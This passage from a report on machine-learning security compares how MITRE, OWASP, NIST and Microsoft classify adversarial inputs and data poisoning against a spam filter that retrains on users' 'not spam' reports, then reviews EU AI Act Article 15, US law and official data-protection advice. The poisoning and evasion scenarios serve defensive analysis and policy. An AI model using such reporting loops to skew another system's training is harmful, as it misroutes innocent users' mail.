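None of them describes a company that trains on strangers' data without adequate checks. A companion list, MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, adds 13 ordinary software weaknesses that often appear in AI products, including deserialisation of untrusted data. An analyst can therefore find a precise entry for vLLM's tensor flaw but not for an unguarded "not spam" button. MITRE says it still has difficulty separating attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible, and it expects to update both lists often.

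OWASP's 2023 list of machine learning risks and the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues avoid this difficulty by classifying attacks. OWASP has separate entries for input manipulation, data poisoning and model skewing. NIST separates evasion, its term for attacks with adversarial inputs, from poisoning. Classifying attacks helps a team think of what could go wrong, but it doesn't establish which product is defective or who should repair it.

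Microsoft classifies reports about its AI systems by what the attacker can do. An adversarial input is critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions in that user's name, without that user doing anything. If the user has to click something, the severity drops one level, to "important". If the attacker can only influence the output, Microsoft treats the report as a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately.

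Poisoning has critical severity if the model's decisions affect other users, and low severity if they affect only the attacker. An older triage guide by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) describes both kinds of attack, including one that forces harmless emails into the spam folder, but refers readers to Microsoft's table for the severity levels.

Applied to the mail company, the four schemes give these results:

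| Scheme | A disguised spam message | False reports that move the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE | CWE-1039 | No AI-specific entry |
| OWASP's 2023 list | Input manipulation | Model skewing |
| NIST | Evasion | Poisoning |
| Microsoft | Probably a content-related issue | Probably critical |

Microsoft's table supports the view that the retraining loop is the greater danger, at least for a mail filter. But it defines poisoning as tampering with a model or its training data, and a spammer who presses "not spam" is using a feature as the company designed it. The company might say this is abuse for its anti-spam team to handle and not a software vulnerability, but customers would lose the same mail whichever team handled the report.

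### Legal duties and official advice

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and adversarial inputs.

For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 15 also requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This requirement fits a company that labels stored mail with its filter's own verdicts. The article's part about poisoning better fits false reports from outsiders.

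These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include some systems for hiring and credit decisions. For AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, they start on 2 August 2028. An ordinary spam filter would probably fall into neither group, so the mail company may never have a duty under Article 15.

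The EU postponed the rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the matching requirements. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, covering quality management. Providers preparing for 2027 therefore still have no official standard for how much protection against poisoning is enough.

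The United States had no comprehensive AI law when Musser and colleagues wrote in 2023, but some general laws could apply. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) maintained that failing to reasonably secure customers' data could be an unfair business practice. Musser and colleagues thought the agency might take a similar view of vulnerable AI systems, though its authority over security was uncertain. A company that advertised its filter as robust while ignoring a foreseeable weakness could also face a deception claim. Courts had decided very few cybersecurity cases on their merits, so operators had little guidance on what they owed their customers.

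It is also unclear when an attack breaks US anti-hacking law. Much of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depends on unauthorised access, and a spammer who uses his own account to report mail may have permission to use the report button. The Act also prohibits damaging a computer without authorisation, and defines damage broadly enough to include harm to the integrity of data. The workshop participants advised against a new law on attacking AI, because it could criminalise legitimate activity and existing laws probably cover many malicious attacks.

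Official guidance goes into more practical detail but doesn't bind most companies. In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published joint advice on protecting AI data. They recommend tracking where data came from, using digital signatures to detect tampering, and looking for suspicious records before training. A signature can show that nobody has changed a customer's "not spam" report since the company stored it, but not that the report was truthful.

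OWASP's *Development-time threats*, which is also voluntary, covers models that keep training on data collected in use. It advises operators to protect that data in the live system as carefully as other training data by keeping it in a separate area, restricting who can change it and watching for suspicious edits. Like signatures, these measures mainly stop people from tampering with records after the company has accepted them. The mail company would still need its own limits on each account and tests of each new filter. Mail providers could require both in their contracts with the company.
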